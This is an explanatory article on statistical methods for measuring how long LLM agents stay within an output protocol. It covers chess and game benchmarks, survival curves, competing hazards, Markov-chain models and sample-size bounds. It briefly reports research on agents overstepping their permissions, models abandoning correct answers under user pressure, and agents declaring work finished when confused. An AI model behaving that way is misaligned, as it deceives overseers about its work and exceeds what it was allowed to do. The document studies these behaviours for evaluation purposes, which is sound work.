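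In the paper, an average of 64.79% of abnormal finishes came from too many wrong actions, 13.96% from the ten-turn limit, and 21.25% from errors such as timeouts. Timeouts and service errors are weak evidence about compliance. Without them, too many wrong actions account for 82% of abnormal finishes. Kolasani and colleagues conclude that most failures come from an inability to call the right command, and that illegal moves play a smaller part. However, they count both unparseable replies and illegal moves as wrong actions, so this breakdown can't separate the two.

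Their count of individual mistakes is better evidence. Of these mistakes, 62.1% were unparseable replies and 37.9% were illegal moves. The conversations suggest that the two kinds of mistake have different causes. Models that sent unparseable replies tended to be wordy and miss the required format. Models that made illegal moves sometimes did so right after receiving a list of legal moves.

A growing record of past replies can't explain any of this, because each move in this test starts a fresh conversation with no record of the game. The prompt before the ninetieth move is as short as the prompt before the first, so a 100-move game is a chain of 100 short tasks. Later moves may still be harder because the positions differ.

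Kolasani and colleagues left out the move history partly because, in early trials, it made some models worse at following instructions. When they later added a list of previous moves for two models, scores rose from 61.7% to 75.0% for Grok 3 Mini and from 73.3% to 76.7% for o4-mini, both at low reasoning effort. Neither model had lost any games to instruction failures in the standard test, so the gains reflect better chess and don't show whether history helps or harms compliance.

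### Game Duration and mistakes per 1,000 moves

The test's public *LLM Chess Leaderboard* measures endurance with Game Duration, which it defines as the share of the maximum game length that a model completes. It adds that 100% means no game stopped because of an invented move or action. These two descriptions give different scores for quick wins. In the 30-game experiment, o3 at medium effort won every game, in an average of 40 half-moves (single moves by one side) out of a possible 200. Its score would be 20% by the first description and 100% by the second.

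DeepSeek-R1's results help check which description applies, and they suggest that wins count as complete games. Only 41.9% of its games ended naturally, and its average game lasted about 44% of the maximum length, but Kolasani and colleagues report a Game Duration of 62.4%. Crediting every finished game with the full length and every interrupted game with the length it reached would produce that number if the interrupted games averaged about 35 moves by each side, which fits the other figures.

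This avoids penalizing a model for winning quickly, as average game length would. But it gives the same 100% to o3, which had to make about 20 moves per game, and to Qwen2.5-Max, which had to make nearly 100 and so showed about five times as much endurance per game. A survival curve accounts for this difference by treating a quick win as a censored episode.

Mistakes per 1,000 moves, the other common measure, includes errors that the model later repaired. The average was 122.7 unparseable replies and 74.9 illegal moves, or about 198 mistakes per 1,000 moves. Because the denominator is moves, the error rate per reply is lower than 20%. It would be about 6% if the models sent three valid commands for each move, and about 16% if they sent only one. The measure also doesn't distinguish single errors, which a retry could fix, from three in a row.

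According to the leaderboard, the stronger reasoning models of 2025 have mastered both the instructions and the random opponent. The leaderboard now sorts models first by Elo, a rating of playing strength, and uses Game Duration only to break ties. Games against a chess engine of adjustable strength count toward the rating. A model that the engine checkmates after 30 moves has again had fewer chances to break the protocol, so a stronger opponent doesn't necessarily make the compliance test harder.

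### Supplying the legal moves

Without a list of legal moves to copy from, a model has to work out from the position which moves are legal. Kolasani and colleagues tested models with and without the command that lists legal moves, keeping the board notation the same. Removing the command lowered the score, which counts a draw as half a win, from 63.3% to 36.7% for Grok 3 Mini and from 95.0% to 86.7% for o4-mini, again at low effort.

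The score combines forfeits with ordinary chess results, but Grok's score still allows a rough estimate of its forfeits. A score of 36.7% means it lost at least 27% of its games. The random player almost never checkmated a reasoning model in the main experiment, so most of those losses were probably forfeits after repeated illegal moves. A single convenience in the harness may therefore have made the difference between no forfeits and a forfeit in every fourth game, with the same model and the same game. The experiment had only 30 games per version, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

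In *SPIN-Bench*, Yao and colleagues list the legal moves in every prompt. Models play worse as the games become more complex. OpenAI's o1 chose one of a solver's three best moves 83.1% of the time in Connect Four but only 45.9% of the time in chess. These figures measure the quality of play rather than compliance, because a weak move is still legal. A model with a list to copy from and ten retries could be careless about the rules and still finish its games. To measure how complexity affects compliance, a designer would need to vary the game, keep the retry limit fixed, and run each game with and without the list.

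The protocol can also add complexity. In another version of the chess test, the prompt supplied the board and the legal moves, leaving `make_move` as the only command. Scores rose from 73.3% to 96.7% for o4-mini and from 61.7% to 71.7% for Grok. Neither model had forfeited any games before the change, so the gains came from better chess. A model that does break the format should also make fewer format errors, because it has to send only one reply per move instead of three.

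### Four games with four different penalties

The effect of the penalty is easiest to see in a competition that used several penalties at once. *MINDGAMES* (Wang, Thöni, Kempinski and colleagues, 2026) reports on 944 agents that 76 teams entered in a contest at the NeurIPS 2025 machine learning conference. The agents played four text games. Teams could keep improving their entries during an open ladder stage but could not change them in the final stage.

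| Game | What the harness does with an invalid action | Games with an error, ladder | Games with an error, final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colonel Blotto | Allows one retry; two invalid actions in a row lose the game | 16.5% | 8.5% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma, three players | Replaces it with "cooperate" | 0% | 0% |
| Codenames | Ends the game at once for an illegal clue; may skip the turn for other faults | 85.4% | 38.6% |
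| Secret Mafia | Eliminates a player after two invalid votes in a row; silently corrects some other actions | 77.9% | 50.3% |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the harness turned every unusable decision into a legal one, so the recorded errors are zero whether or not the agents made formatting errors. In Codenames, where players give one-word clues to help a partner find hidden words, all the recorded errors in the final were clues that broke the game's rules, and each ended a game. In Secret Mafia, a game about finding hidden enemies, the error count includes mistakes that the harness corrected without stopping play. A ranking of the four games by these percentages would mostly reflect differences in how errors were handled and counted.

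Colonel Blotto is closest to a plain test of format. In each of nine rounds, an agent divides up to 20 units among three fields by writing, for example, `[A7 B7 C6]`. A reply in prose doesn't parse. The reply `[A9 B9 C9]` parses but spends 27 units, so it is illegal. Between the ladder and the final, the share of failed games due to unparseable output rose from 62.2% to 89.6%, which looks as though formatting was getting worse. The counts show the opposite:

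| Cause of failure in Colonel Blotto | Ladder (7,828 games) | Final (1,491 games) |
|---|---|---|
| Unparseable input | 815 (10.4% of games) | 114 (7.6%) |
| Illegal allocation of units | 479 (6.1% of games) | 11 (0.7%) |

Unparseable replies fell by about a quarter and illegal allocations by almost 90%, so unparseable replies made up a larger share of a smaller total. Only the rate of failures per game or turn shows how long an agent is likely to last, because one type of error can become a larger share of failures even as its rate falls.

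Even the failure rate in the final depends heavily on one entry. An agent from the team Odyssean caused an error in 77 of its 79 games, roughly three fifths of all the failed Blotto games in that stage. Without those 79 games, the rate would have been about 3.5% instead of 8.5%. The three best agents in the division for small models lost none of their 446 games to such errors, though they may have given single invalid replies, because the harness accepted a valid retry after one invalid reply. Teams repaired their agents, which may explain why the failure rate dropped between the stages, but the number of agents in Blotto also fell from 232 to 47, and some of the least reliable may have been among those that left.

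Forfeits affect the other players too. The winning Secret Mafia agent in the small-model division made errors in 4 of its 130 games, while at least one opponent made an error in 129 of them. In 61 games, an opponent's error led to a forfeit. *MINDGAMES* concludes that rankings in this game mainly reflect who survived other agents' mistakes. In a study of compliance, a game that stops because of one agent's error is a censored episode for all the others. Secret Mafia games that broke off lasted fewer than three turns on average, out of an expected eight to twelve, so they provide almost no information about how long the surviving agents could have kept to the protocol.

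## Estimating the survival curve

One survival curve can combine episodes that stopped at different turns and for different reasons, as long as each episode counts only for the turns it lasted. Suppose a harness with a limit of 50 turns and no retries runs an agent ten times. Four episodes end in a violation, at turns 5, 12, 12 and 30. Three stop early without a violation, at turns 8, 20 and 40, and the other three reach turn 50.

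Three of the ten episodes stopped early without a violation, so the agent's chance of getting through 50 turns without one is hard to estimate. Six episodes, including those three, had no violation, which suggests 60%, but this treats an episode that stopped after eight turns as if it had lasted 50. Leaving out the three early stops gives three out of seven, or 43%, but discards 68 valid replies. Counting the early stops as failures gives 30%, although no violation occurred in those episodes.

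### The Kaplan-Meier estimator

The standard solution comes from Edward Kaplan and Paul Meier, who published it in 1958. For each turn *t*, let n(t) be the number of episodes that played that turn and d(t) the number whose first violation came there. The estimated hazard is h(t) = d(t)/n(t), and the survival curve is a running product:

S(t) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(t))

To get through turn 12, an episode has to get through turn 11 and then pass the check once more, so the probabilities multiply. Turns without a violation multiply the product by 1, which leaves three turns to calculate:

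| Turn | Episodes at risk | Violations | Hazard | Survival after this turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| 12 | 8 | 2 | 0.25 | 0.90 × 0.75 = 0.675 |
| 30 | 5 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.675 × 0.80 = 0.54 |

The episode that stopped at turn 8 counts as at risk through turn 8 but not after, so the violations at turn 12 occur in two of the eight episodes still at risk. The estimated probability of getting through turn 50 without a violation is 54%.

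Per-turn accuracy on the same data is 273 out of 277, or 98.6%. At a constant hazard matching that accuracy, survival would be 65% at turn 30 and 48% at turn 50. The Kaplan-Meier curve is lower at turn 30 and higher at turn 50 because all four violations happened by turn 30, while the constant hazard spreads them evenly over all the turns played. With only ten episodes, chance could easily explain the difference.

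### Quick wins and other early endings

Average episode length is a misleading measure of endurance when an agent can end an episode early by succeeding. In the 30-game chess experiment by Kolasani and colleagues, o3 at medium effort averaged 40.1 half-moves per game and Qwen2.5-Max averaged 197.4. Neither model had an instruction failure, and o3's games were shorter only because it won quickly. DeepSeek-R1 lost 60% of its games through instruction failures, yet its games averaged 88.2 half-moves, more than twice as long as o3's.

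With o3's wins censored, the survival curves for o3 and Qwen both stay at 100%, but there is no estimate for o3 beyond its longest game.

The Kaplan-Meier estimator assumes that episodes which end before a violation would have faced the same hazard afterwards as the ones that continue. A turn limit that is the same for every episode can't break this assumption, and a random service outage probably doesn't. Ending episodes when the agent completes the task often breaks it, because easy tasks finish sooner and may also cause fewer violations.

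Suppose half of an agent's tasks are easy and half are hard. The easy tasks end at turn 10, and the agent never breaks the protocol on them. The hard tasks last all 50 turns, with a 2% hazard at every turn. Only hard tasks remain after turn 10, so the estimated survival curve applies their hazard to all tasks from then on and falls to about 41% at turn 50. This estimate is too low, because the true figure would have been 68% if the easy tasks had continued to turn 50 without a violation.

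There is some evidence that whether an agent finishes a task depends heavily on the task. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) describes a predictor that uses only fixed properties of a software task, known before any agent starts on it. On *SWE-bench Verified*, a set of real bug reports, the predictor scores 0.841 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 means that every task the agent will solve ranks above every task it won't. This result is about task success, and it is unknown whether protocol violations follow task difficulty as closely.

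The bias can also make the curve too high. If an agent declares the job finished whenever it becomes confused, its runs end just when a violation was likely. A designer can avoid both problems by using tasks that cannot end early, such as processing a fixed list of 200 records. Otherwise, estimating separate curves for groups of similar tasks is much safer than estimating a single pooled curve.

### Competing endings

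Censoring successful episodes gives an estimate of how long the agent would keep to the protocol if the work never ran out. An operator may care more about how many real runs will end in a violation. For that estimate, success is a competing event, because a finished episode can no longer violate the protocol.

Bouke (2026), in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, applies the standard statistics of competing endings to agents that overstep their permissions. The same formula works for protocol violations. Let v(t) be the hazard of a violation at turn *t* and h(t) the total hazard of all endings. The share of episodes that end in a violation by turn *K* is then

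F(K) = the sum, for t from 1 to K, of v(t) × (1 − h(1)) × … × (1 − h(t−1))

Each term is the chance that an episode is still running at turn *t* and breaks the protocol there. The Aalen-Johansen estimator calculates this share from data and can still treat outages as censored.

If the three early stops in the ten-episode example were finished tasks, the terms are 0.10 at turn 5, 0.20 at turn 12 and 0.10 at turn 30, which add up to 0.40, or 40%. The remaining 60% is the raw share from the start of the section. So the raw share correctly estimates how often this agent avoids a violation on this mix of tasks, while 54% estimates its chance of producing 50 valid replies in a row.

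With constant hazards and no turn limit, the share of episodes that end in a violation is v/h, where v is the chance of a violation at each turn and h is the chance that the episode ends at that turn, through either a violation or completion. An agent with a 1% chance of a violation and a 1% chance of finishing at each turn breaks the protocol in half its episodes. An agent with the same chance of a violation but a 9% chance of finishing breaks it in only a tenth. The second agent completes more episodes because it finishes sooner, though its individual replies are no more reliable.

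Many published evaluations don't distinguish between the ways an episode can end clearly enough for this analysis. In Bouke's audit of 102 agent-safety evaluations, 79 counted running out of budget as a failure. Doing the same in the ten-episode example would raise the number of failures from four to seven. Bouke also points out that an agent that knows its budget may behave differently as the limit approaches, so a curve measured with a 50-turn limit may not match the first 50 turns of one measured with a 200-turn limit.

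Agents can differ sharply in how their runs end, even on the same tasks. *Reveree* (2026) classifies 852 failed runs by agents that try to work out what a compiled program does. Half ran out of budget, 25% gave up, 19% reached a cap on planning rounds, 4% had tool errors, and 2% timed out or were killed. But the Codex agent gave up in 98% of its failures, while the GPT-5 agent mostly ran out of budget. In a protocol study, censoring runs because the agent gave up is much more suspect than censoring them at a budget limit, which is fairly harmless. Using one censoring rule for both agents could therefore bias the comparison.

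### Which numbers to report

Survival at a few fixed turns is the easiest summary to compare across studies, provided the number of episodes at risk is reported with it. In the example, survival is 90% at turn 10 with eight episodes at risk, 67.5% at turn 25 with five, and 54% at turn 50 with three. Without the counts, readers can't see how little data supports the last figure.

The horizon length at 80% is 12 turns, where the curve drops from 90% to 67.5%. The 50% horizon is beyond the turn limit, so it should be reported as "more than 50". Entering it as 50 in an average would understate the horizon.

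The restricted mean is defined even when the survival curve never falls to 50%. It is the area under the curve up to a chosen turn. For a limit of 50 whole turns, that area is S(0) + S(1) + … + S(49). Here the sum is 5 turns at 1, 7 at 0.90, 18 at 0.675 and 20 at 0.54, or 34.25. This estimates how many of the first 50 turns an average episode would last if only violations could end it, counting the turn with the violation. The average observed length is lower, at 27.7 turns, because some tasks finished early. Restricted means are comparable only if they use the same limit, since extending it to 100 turns would raise the figure without any change in the agent.

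All of this assumes that an episode has at most one violation. If the harness allows retries, an episode can have several, and neither the strict curve (up to the first violation) nor the lenient one (up to the violation that ends the run) includes what happens between those points. The number of violations per 100 turns captures some of this, but three bad replies in a row may have one cause, so the analysis should treat each episode as one unit when calculating uncertainty.

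It also helps to measure the rate of violations after a clean start separately from the rate after an earlier violation. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) does this for 270 conversations with four model replies each, using a model judge to look for undesirable conduct. Its "repeat rate" is the share of conversations with a violation in the first reply that have another in the last three. Dividing this by the share of conversations with a clean first reply that have a violation in the last three gives a ratio, which would be 1 if the first reply didn't help predict later violations. In these conversations, an opening violation predicts later ones. Some requests may be more likely to provoke violations than others, so the ratio alone doesn't prove that one violation causes the next.

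### Comparing conditions with hazard regression

A study may want to compare two message formats, or short and long prompts, while holding other things equal. Hazard regression does this with a table that has one row for every turn of every episode. The row contains a 1 if the first violation came on that turn and a 0 if it didn't. The ten episodes would give 277 rows, four of them with a 1. Censored episodes need no special treatment, because they just stop adding rows. A logistic regression then fits

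log(h / (1 − h)) = α(t) + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …

where α(t) is a baseline for each turn and each *x* describes a condition, for example 1 for XML and 0 for JSON. Four violations are far too few to estimate 50 separate baselines, so a small study would use a smooth function of the turn number instead.

Raising *e* to the power β gives an odds ratio. If the baseline hazard is 1% per turn and a condition has an odds ratio of 2, the hazard rises to 1.98%. The probability of surviving 50 turns then falls from 61% to 37%.

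The largest application to agents is the delayed-reward study, *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, which adapts a well-known experiment on children's self-control. At each of 20 steps, an agent answers either "I wait" or "I eat the marshmallow". Eating earns one point and ends the episode, while waiting through all 20 steps earns two. The study ran 84,540 episodes with eight models, including Claude 3 Haiku, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek 3.1, all now well behind the frontier. The event is eating the marshmallow, which the rules permit. About 6% of agents ate it at the first opportunity, and 17.6% did so at some point.

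Telling the agent to act as a child, rather than an adult, multiplied the odds of claiming at each step by 8.65. Requiring it to question itself before answering raised the odds slightly (odds ratio 1.10). Preventing agents from seeing what others did had almost no effect (odds ratio 0.99).

That last result partly depends on pooling the models. *Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs* (Manakina, Bogdanov and Lung, 2026) reports 19,200 episodes of the same design with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite alone. Isolation reduced the odds of claiming to 0.78 times those of agents that could see others (95% confidence interval 0.73 to 0.83). The odds ratio for the child persona was 66.3. A regression over several models should therefore let each effect differ by model, because averaging can hide an effect that is real for one of them.

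The timing of claims also varied by model. GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku had a low, nearly flat hazard, Gemini and DeepSeek tended to claim early, and Llama 3.1 8B and Devstral Small had a second period of risk late in the episode. The eight-model study reports a median of 17 steps, but 82.4% of its agents never claimed the reward, so the pooled curve has no median within the 20 steps. The 17 may be an average of the medians from each experimental condition, which is how the study summarizes its other medians.

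These two studies partly test protocol compliance, although they measure a different event, because the harness accepts only the two exact strings. Manakina and colleagues log a validation error for anything else and exclude those steps from the main analysis. Only 15 of the 84,540 episodes in the larger study were invalid. Models of that generation could evidently repeat one of two short sentences for up to 20 steps, which is about the easiest protocol possible. Neither study plots a compliance curve, though the step logs would allow it.

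#### Effects that change during the episode

The assumption that an odds ratio is the same at every turn can be false. *Time-to-Inconsistency* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2025) tested it on 36,951 turns from nine models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1. In each conversation, the model first answers a question correctly. The user then tries to talk it out of the answer in up to eight follow-ups, for instance by being rude or citing an expert. The event is the model's first wrong answer.

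The study compared two main types of regression. A Cox model assumes a condition multiplies the hazard by a constant factor, while an accelerated-failure-time model assumes the condition stretches or compresses the time until failure. Both types ranked conversations by risk about equally well, but the Cox models' survival probabilities had nearly twice the average squared error (0.34 against 0.18). A standard test also rejected the Cox assumption for one important variable, the change in wording from one user message to the next. An abrupt change sharply raised the hazard, but by a factor that varied over the conversation.

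Li and colleagues also find, less convincingly, that more total change in wording over a conversation protects against errors, and argue that models adapt. Their accelerated-failure-time models use one total per conversation. If that total stops at the first error, conversations that last longer will automatically have larger totals, which could explain the apparent protection. A protocol study could make the same mistake with context length. A regression on each episode's final token count would make long contexts appear to prevent violations, because only long episodes build up long contexts.

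The remedy is to use each variable's value at the turn being modeled. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) does this with variables that switch from 0 to 1 when a search result leaks information about the benchmark. The event it models is a desirable one, the agent's first correct prediction. In a compliance study, a variable could switch to 1 once the agent's context contains an earlier violation.

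### Survival curves for stories and conversations

*Can LLM Agents Stick to the Script?* (Ma, Yan and colleagues, 2026) presents NCP-Bench, which follows agents for up to 100 turns. The agent narrates an interactive story based on a film, while another model plays a character who tries to rush or derail the plot. After every turn, a model judge checks the narration against a list of established facts and required plot events. The survival event is a conflict that the judge finds and confirms on a second check. Six models each narrated 100 stories. GPT-5.2 lasted longest, with 42% of its stories still free of conflicts after 20 turns.

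Nearly every run ended in a conflict or at the turn limit, so average length is a much better measure here than in chess. GPT-5.2 averaged 32.9 turns. If the hazard were constant and 42% of stories survived to turn 20, the average would be about 23 turns, so the stories that got past turn 20 lasted longer than a constant hazard predicts. The hazard may fall as a story goes on, or some stories may be easier than others.

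Length still doesn't measure how much work the agent did. DeepSeek-V3.2 averaged 15.9 turns but covered 15.4% of the plot, about three times as much per turn as GPT-5.2, which covered 9.9%. Length also depends on the other player. With a cooperative player instead of a disruptive one, GPT-4o-mini's average rose from 22.2 to 46.1 turns, and the number of its stories that reached turn 100 rose from 3 to 19.

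Unlike a program that checks format, a model judge can report a conflict where there is none. If it did so on 1% of turns, it would end 63% of flawless stories by turn 100. Ma and colleagues added the second look for this reason, and human experts disputed only four of the 100 final results they reviewed. The totals still depended on the choice of judge. Three judges found conflicts with required plot events in 26%, 32% and 41% of GPT-4o-mini's stories.

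When an output fails format validation, the benchmark's harness retries it up to twice. After a third failure, the harness ends the run as invalid, which is a separate category from conflicts.

*One Battle After Another* (2025) is closer to protocol compliance, because it tests whether models keep following a user's instructions over up to 50 turns. A conversation ends when the simulated user runs out of patience. Half the conversations had ended by about turn 15 for the three best models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and by about turn 10 for the others. Patience works like a retry limit, so a more patient simulated user would make the measured horizons longer even if the models' replies were the same.

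None of these percentages can be used as a rate of format violations, because a model that contradicts its own story by turn 20 may still write perfect JSON for hundreds of turns. The same methods apply to format violations if the event is defined as the first reply that fails the program's check, or the one that ends the run. Everything else, including the rule for censoring, stays the same. The measurement is also cleaner because the check always returns the same result for the same reply.

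### Agent traces as an absorbing Markov chain

A Kaplan-Meier curve is based only on the turn number, so it leaves out what the agent was doing, such as recovering from an error or calling a tool. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) adds this information with an absorbing Markov chain, a model in which a run moves between a few temporary states until it enters a final one, either success or failure, and stays there. The probability of each move depends only on the current state.

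Suppose an agent has two temporary states, normal and error. At each reply in the normal state, it has a 95% chance of replying validly and continuing the work, a 3% chance of finishing the task, and a 2% chance of making an error that it may still repair. From the error state, it returns to normal half the time, and otherwise the run fails. If *x* is the chance of eventual success from the normal state, the chance from the error state is *x*/2. So *x* = 0.95*x* + 0.02(*x*/2) + 0.03, which gives *x* = 75%.

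For larger chains, the same calculation uses matrices. Let Q hold the probabilities of moving between temporary states, and let *r* hold the probability of moving from each one to success. The matrix N = (I − Q)⁻¹, where I is the identity matrix, gives the expected number of visits to each temporary state. The chance of success within *d* steps is the entry for the starting state in

(I − Q^d) N r

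In the example, the agent spends an average of 25 turns in the normal state and half a turn in the error state, and 42% of runs succeed within 20 turns. The paper calls the fraction of runs that have succeeded by turn *d* a "reliability decay curve", but this fraction rises with *d*, so it is not a survival curve.

The chain is mainly useful for estimating the effect of a local change without rerunning the whole test. If clearer error messages raised the chance of a repair from 50% to 90%, the chance of eventual success in the example would rise from 75% to 94%. This estimate holds only if the change does not affect the other probabilities.

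To build the chain from real logs, the method groups similar steps into states and counts the moves between them. It then checks the fit by comparing predicted and observed times to success. A second check tests whether the previous state improves predictions once the current state is known. In simulations where the previous state did matter, the second check always detected this and the first never did. The second check is essential for long episodes because an agent whose errors depend on mistakes from many turns earlier would violate the model's central assumption.

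So far, the evidence that the method works comes from synthetic logs. For each of seven simulated agent frameworks, the paper generated 400 runs from a known Markov chain, fitted the model to half of them, and predicted the success curve of the other half to within 5.3 percentage points. Because the data came from a Markov chain, this tests the fitting procedure but not whether real agents behave like one.

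Rare violations are also hard to estimate because the method adds one imaginary case to every count so that no probability is exactly zero. With five temporary states and 1,000 observed moves from each, a state that never led to failure still gets a failure probability of 1 in 1,007. Over 300 turns, the added cases alone would give a predicted failure rate of about 26% of episodes for an agent that had never broken the protocol.

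## Choosing how many episodes to run and comparing agents

An agent that never breaks the protocol in a test may just not have run for long enough. If each episode has a probability *p* of a violation and episodes are independent, *n* episodes in a row stay clean with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean record would happen only 5% of the time:

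*U* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

After 30 clean episodes, the bound is 9.5%, so the agent could still fail in nearly one episode out of ten. The rule of three, which divides 3 by the number of episodes, gives almost the same answer. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) applies this kind of reasoning to AI safety tests and traces it to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

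Two agents with the same observed loss rate can have different upper bounds. In the chess test, o3 and o4-mini both lost 0% of their games through bad replies, but o3 played 48 games and o4-mini played 159. The upper bound on the rate of such losses is therefore 6.1% for o3 and 1.9% for o4-mini.

### From clean episodes to clean turns

The same formula works for turns if they are independent. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) calculates that a bound of 0.1% requires about 2,995 trials without an error. So after 3,000 clean turns, the hazard could still be as high as about 0.1% per turn. At that hazard, only 37% of episodes would reach turn 1,000 without a violation. To show that at least 90% would get that far, a study would need about 28,400 clean turns.

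Suppose the 3,000 turns came from 30 episodes of 100 turns each. The bound per episode means that at least 90.5% of episodes get through turn 100, and the bound per turn gives the same figure (0.999^100). Counting turns therefore adds nothing at turn 100. It only allows a prediction for longer episodes, which assumes that turns are independent and the hazard is constant.

The assumption that turns are independent can be badly wrong. Suppose an agent starts 8% of its episodes in the wrong format and never corrects itself, so that 8% of all turns would be violations if the harness let every episode run to the end. There is still an 8% chance that 30 episodes would all be clean, and the researcher would then report a violation rate below 0.1% when the true rate is 8%. The per-episode bound would still be correct, because it assumes nothing about turns within an episode. To show 90% survival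 at turn 1,000, it is much safer to rely on 29 clean episodes of 1,000 turns each than on 29,000 clean turns added up from short episodes.

The count must also exclude trials that couldn't have failed. *Bounded Loops* (2026) tests whether a harness wrongly accepts defective work, using 209 test cases with a deliberate defect and 62 without one. The harness accepted none of the defective cases. An early version of the study divided by all 271 cases and reported an upper bound of 1.4% on the wrong-acceptance rate. But a case without a defect can't be wrongly accepted, so the correct bound used only the 209 defective cases and was 1.8%. A protocol study would make the same mistake if it counted turns where the harness, rather than the model, wrote the message.

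That study uses a two-sided interval, which would give 11% for 30 clean episodes instead of 9.5%, so a report should state which formula it uses. The number of episodes should also be fixed in advance, because checking the results after every episode to decide when to stop requires a different method.

### Why repeated runs are not new tasks

Episodes of the same task can also depend on each other, because they share its instructions, its data and any trap it contains. If an agent has no violations in 20 runs of each of 20 tasks, treating the 400 episodes as independent gives an upper bound of 0.75% on the violation rate per episode. But the study sampled only 20 tasks, so up to 14% of the tasks in the wider set they came from could still cause a violation within 20 runs.

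Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, separate these two sources of uncertainty. Suppose a study runs each of *M* tasks *N* times. Let *B* be the variance of the true success probability between tasks, and *W* the average of *p*(1 − *p*) over tasks, which measures how much results vary between runs of one task. The variance of the overall success rate is

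(*B* + *W*/*N*) / *M*

Adding runs per task shrinks only the second term, while adding tasks shrinks both. In their simulation of 20 tasks with 20 runs each, the correct standard error is 0.073. Treating all 400 runs as independent tasks gives 0.025, which makes the result look almost three times as precise as it is.

The formula also shows how to spend a budget. If success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, as in that simulation, the expected standard errors are:

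| Tasks | Runs per task | Total runs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 400 | 0.068 |
| 20 | 100 | 2,000 | 0.065 |
| 100 | 4 | 400 | 0.035 |
| 400 | 1 | 400 | 0.025 |

Running the same 20 tasks five times as often barely reduces the error, while spreading the original 400 runs over 400 tasks cuts it by almost two thirds. Repeated runs are still needed to measure how much an agent varies on a single task. They are also enough if the question concerns only those 20 tasks, because more runs can then make the estimate as precise as needed.

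A survival curve has no simple formula like this, but resampling by task works for almost any statistic:

1. Draw as many tasks as the study has, at random and with replacement, so that some tasks appear twice and others not at all.
2. Keep every episode of each task drawn, with all its turns and its censoring.
3. Recalculate the statistic, such as survival at turn 100.
4. Repeat this a few thousand times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

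Resampling fails for a perfect record because every resample is also perfect, so the interval has zero width. Milletarì and Kundu point out that the usual standard error has the same problem when every run of a task succeeds or every run fails. The bound for perfect records avoids this problem if *n* is the number of tasks.

The choice of tasks can matter more than their number. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) took several grade-school mathematics problems and generated about 100,000 versions of each by changing the names and numbers. On one problem, 82% of the wrong answers from gpt-oss-20b, at low reasoning effort, came from versions containing the fraction 2/7. They therefore sampled failure-prone versions more often and corrected for the oversampling, which cut the model calls needed for a given precision by a factor of up to 156.

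Protocol violations may cluster in the same way. Suppose 1% of an agent's records contain a quotation mark, and the agent breaks the format on 20% of those and never on the rest. The true violation rate is 0.2%, so a random sample of 1,000 records would contain about two violations. If half of the sample had quotation marks instead, there would be about 100. Each would be given a weight of 0.01/0.5, or 0.02, because records with quotation marks are 50 times as common in this sample as in the agent's usual records. The estimate is still 100 × 0.02 / 1,000 = 0.2%, but with about a seventh of the standard error. The method requires knowing beforehand which inputs are likely to cause violations, so it can miss a kind of failure that nobody has seen yet.

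### Pass^k and its two estimators

A survival curve measures how far a single run gets. Pass^k, which the customer-service benchmark τ-bench introduced in 2024, is the probability that *k* separate runs of the same task all succeed. If a task has success probability *p* and its runs are independent, its pass^k is *p*^*k*, and a benchmark reports the average over tasks. The similarly named pass@k is the probability that at least one of *k* runs succeeds, so it rises with *k* while pass^k falls.

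Suppose an agent completes 90% of its 100-turn episodes without a violation. The probability that ten separate episodes are all clean, pass^10, is 0.9^10, or about 35%. A single 1,000-turn episode would have the same chance of being clean if the hazard stayed constant. But each short episode starts with an empty history, while the long one may end with 999 earlier replies in the context. Pass^k doesn't measure whether the longer history makes violations more likely.

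Estimating pass^k from a few runs is difficult. *AgentWorld* (Agarwal, Das and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that succeeds in 8 of 10 runs. The standard unbiased estimator is the share of all possible sets of *k* runs in which every run succeeded. With *c* successes in *n* runs, this is C(*c*, *k*)/C(*n*, *k*), where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs from *n*. There are 45 ways to choose eight runs from ten, and only one contains all eight successes, so the estimate of pass^8 is 1/45, or 2.2%. The other common estimator raises the observed success rate to the eighth power, which gives 0.8^8, or 16.8%.

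Agarwal and colleagues interpret the 2.2% as the chance that eight users in a row have a good experience. That is too strong a conclusion from ten runs. For pass^8, the unbiased estimator can produce only four values:

| Successes in 10 runs | Unbiased pass^8 | Success rate to the eighth power |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0% | 5.8% |
| 8 | 2.2% | 16.8% |
| 9 | 20% | 43.0% |
| 10 | 100% | 100% |

If the true success rate is 80%, the true pass^8 is 16.8%. Over many sets of ten runs, the unbiased estimator averages 16.8%, although individual estimates can be far off. The other estimator is right when there are 8 successes, but it averages 28.7% because its overestimates for 9 and 10 successes outweigh its underestimates. The unbiased estimator is therefore better for averages over many tasks, but neither is reliable for a single task when *k* is close to *n*. With 80 successes in 100 runs, they nearly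 agree: the unbiased estimator gives 15.6% and the other gives 16.8%.

*Don't Pass@k* recommends a Bayesian analysis, which shows how uncertain the estimated success rate is. The analysis starts with how plausible each success rate is before the runs, then updates this with the results. If every rate is equally plausible at first, 8 successes in 10 runs give a 95% range of 48% to 94% for the success rate and 0.3% to 61% for pass^8.

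### Thinkingbox: 20 runs of 507 tasks

The largest differences between occasional and repeated success come from the Thinkingbox benchmark. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (August 2026) ran 18 models 20 times on each of 507 business tasks, such as changing a hotel booking or processing a refund. The agent talks to a simulated customer and uses tools that change a database. A run succeeds only if the final database exactly matches the expected one, and 30 of the tasks also have requirements for the agent's last message.

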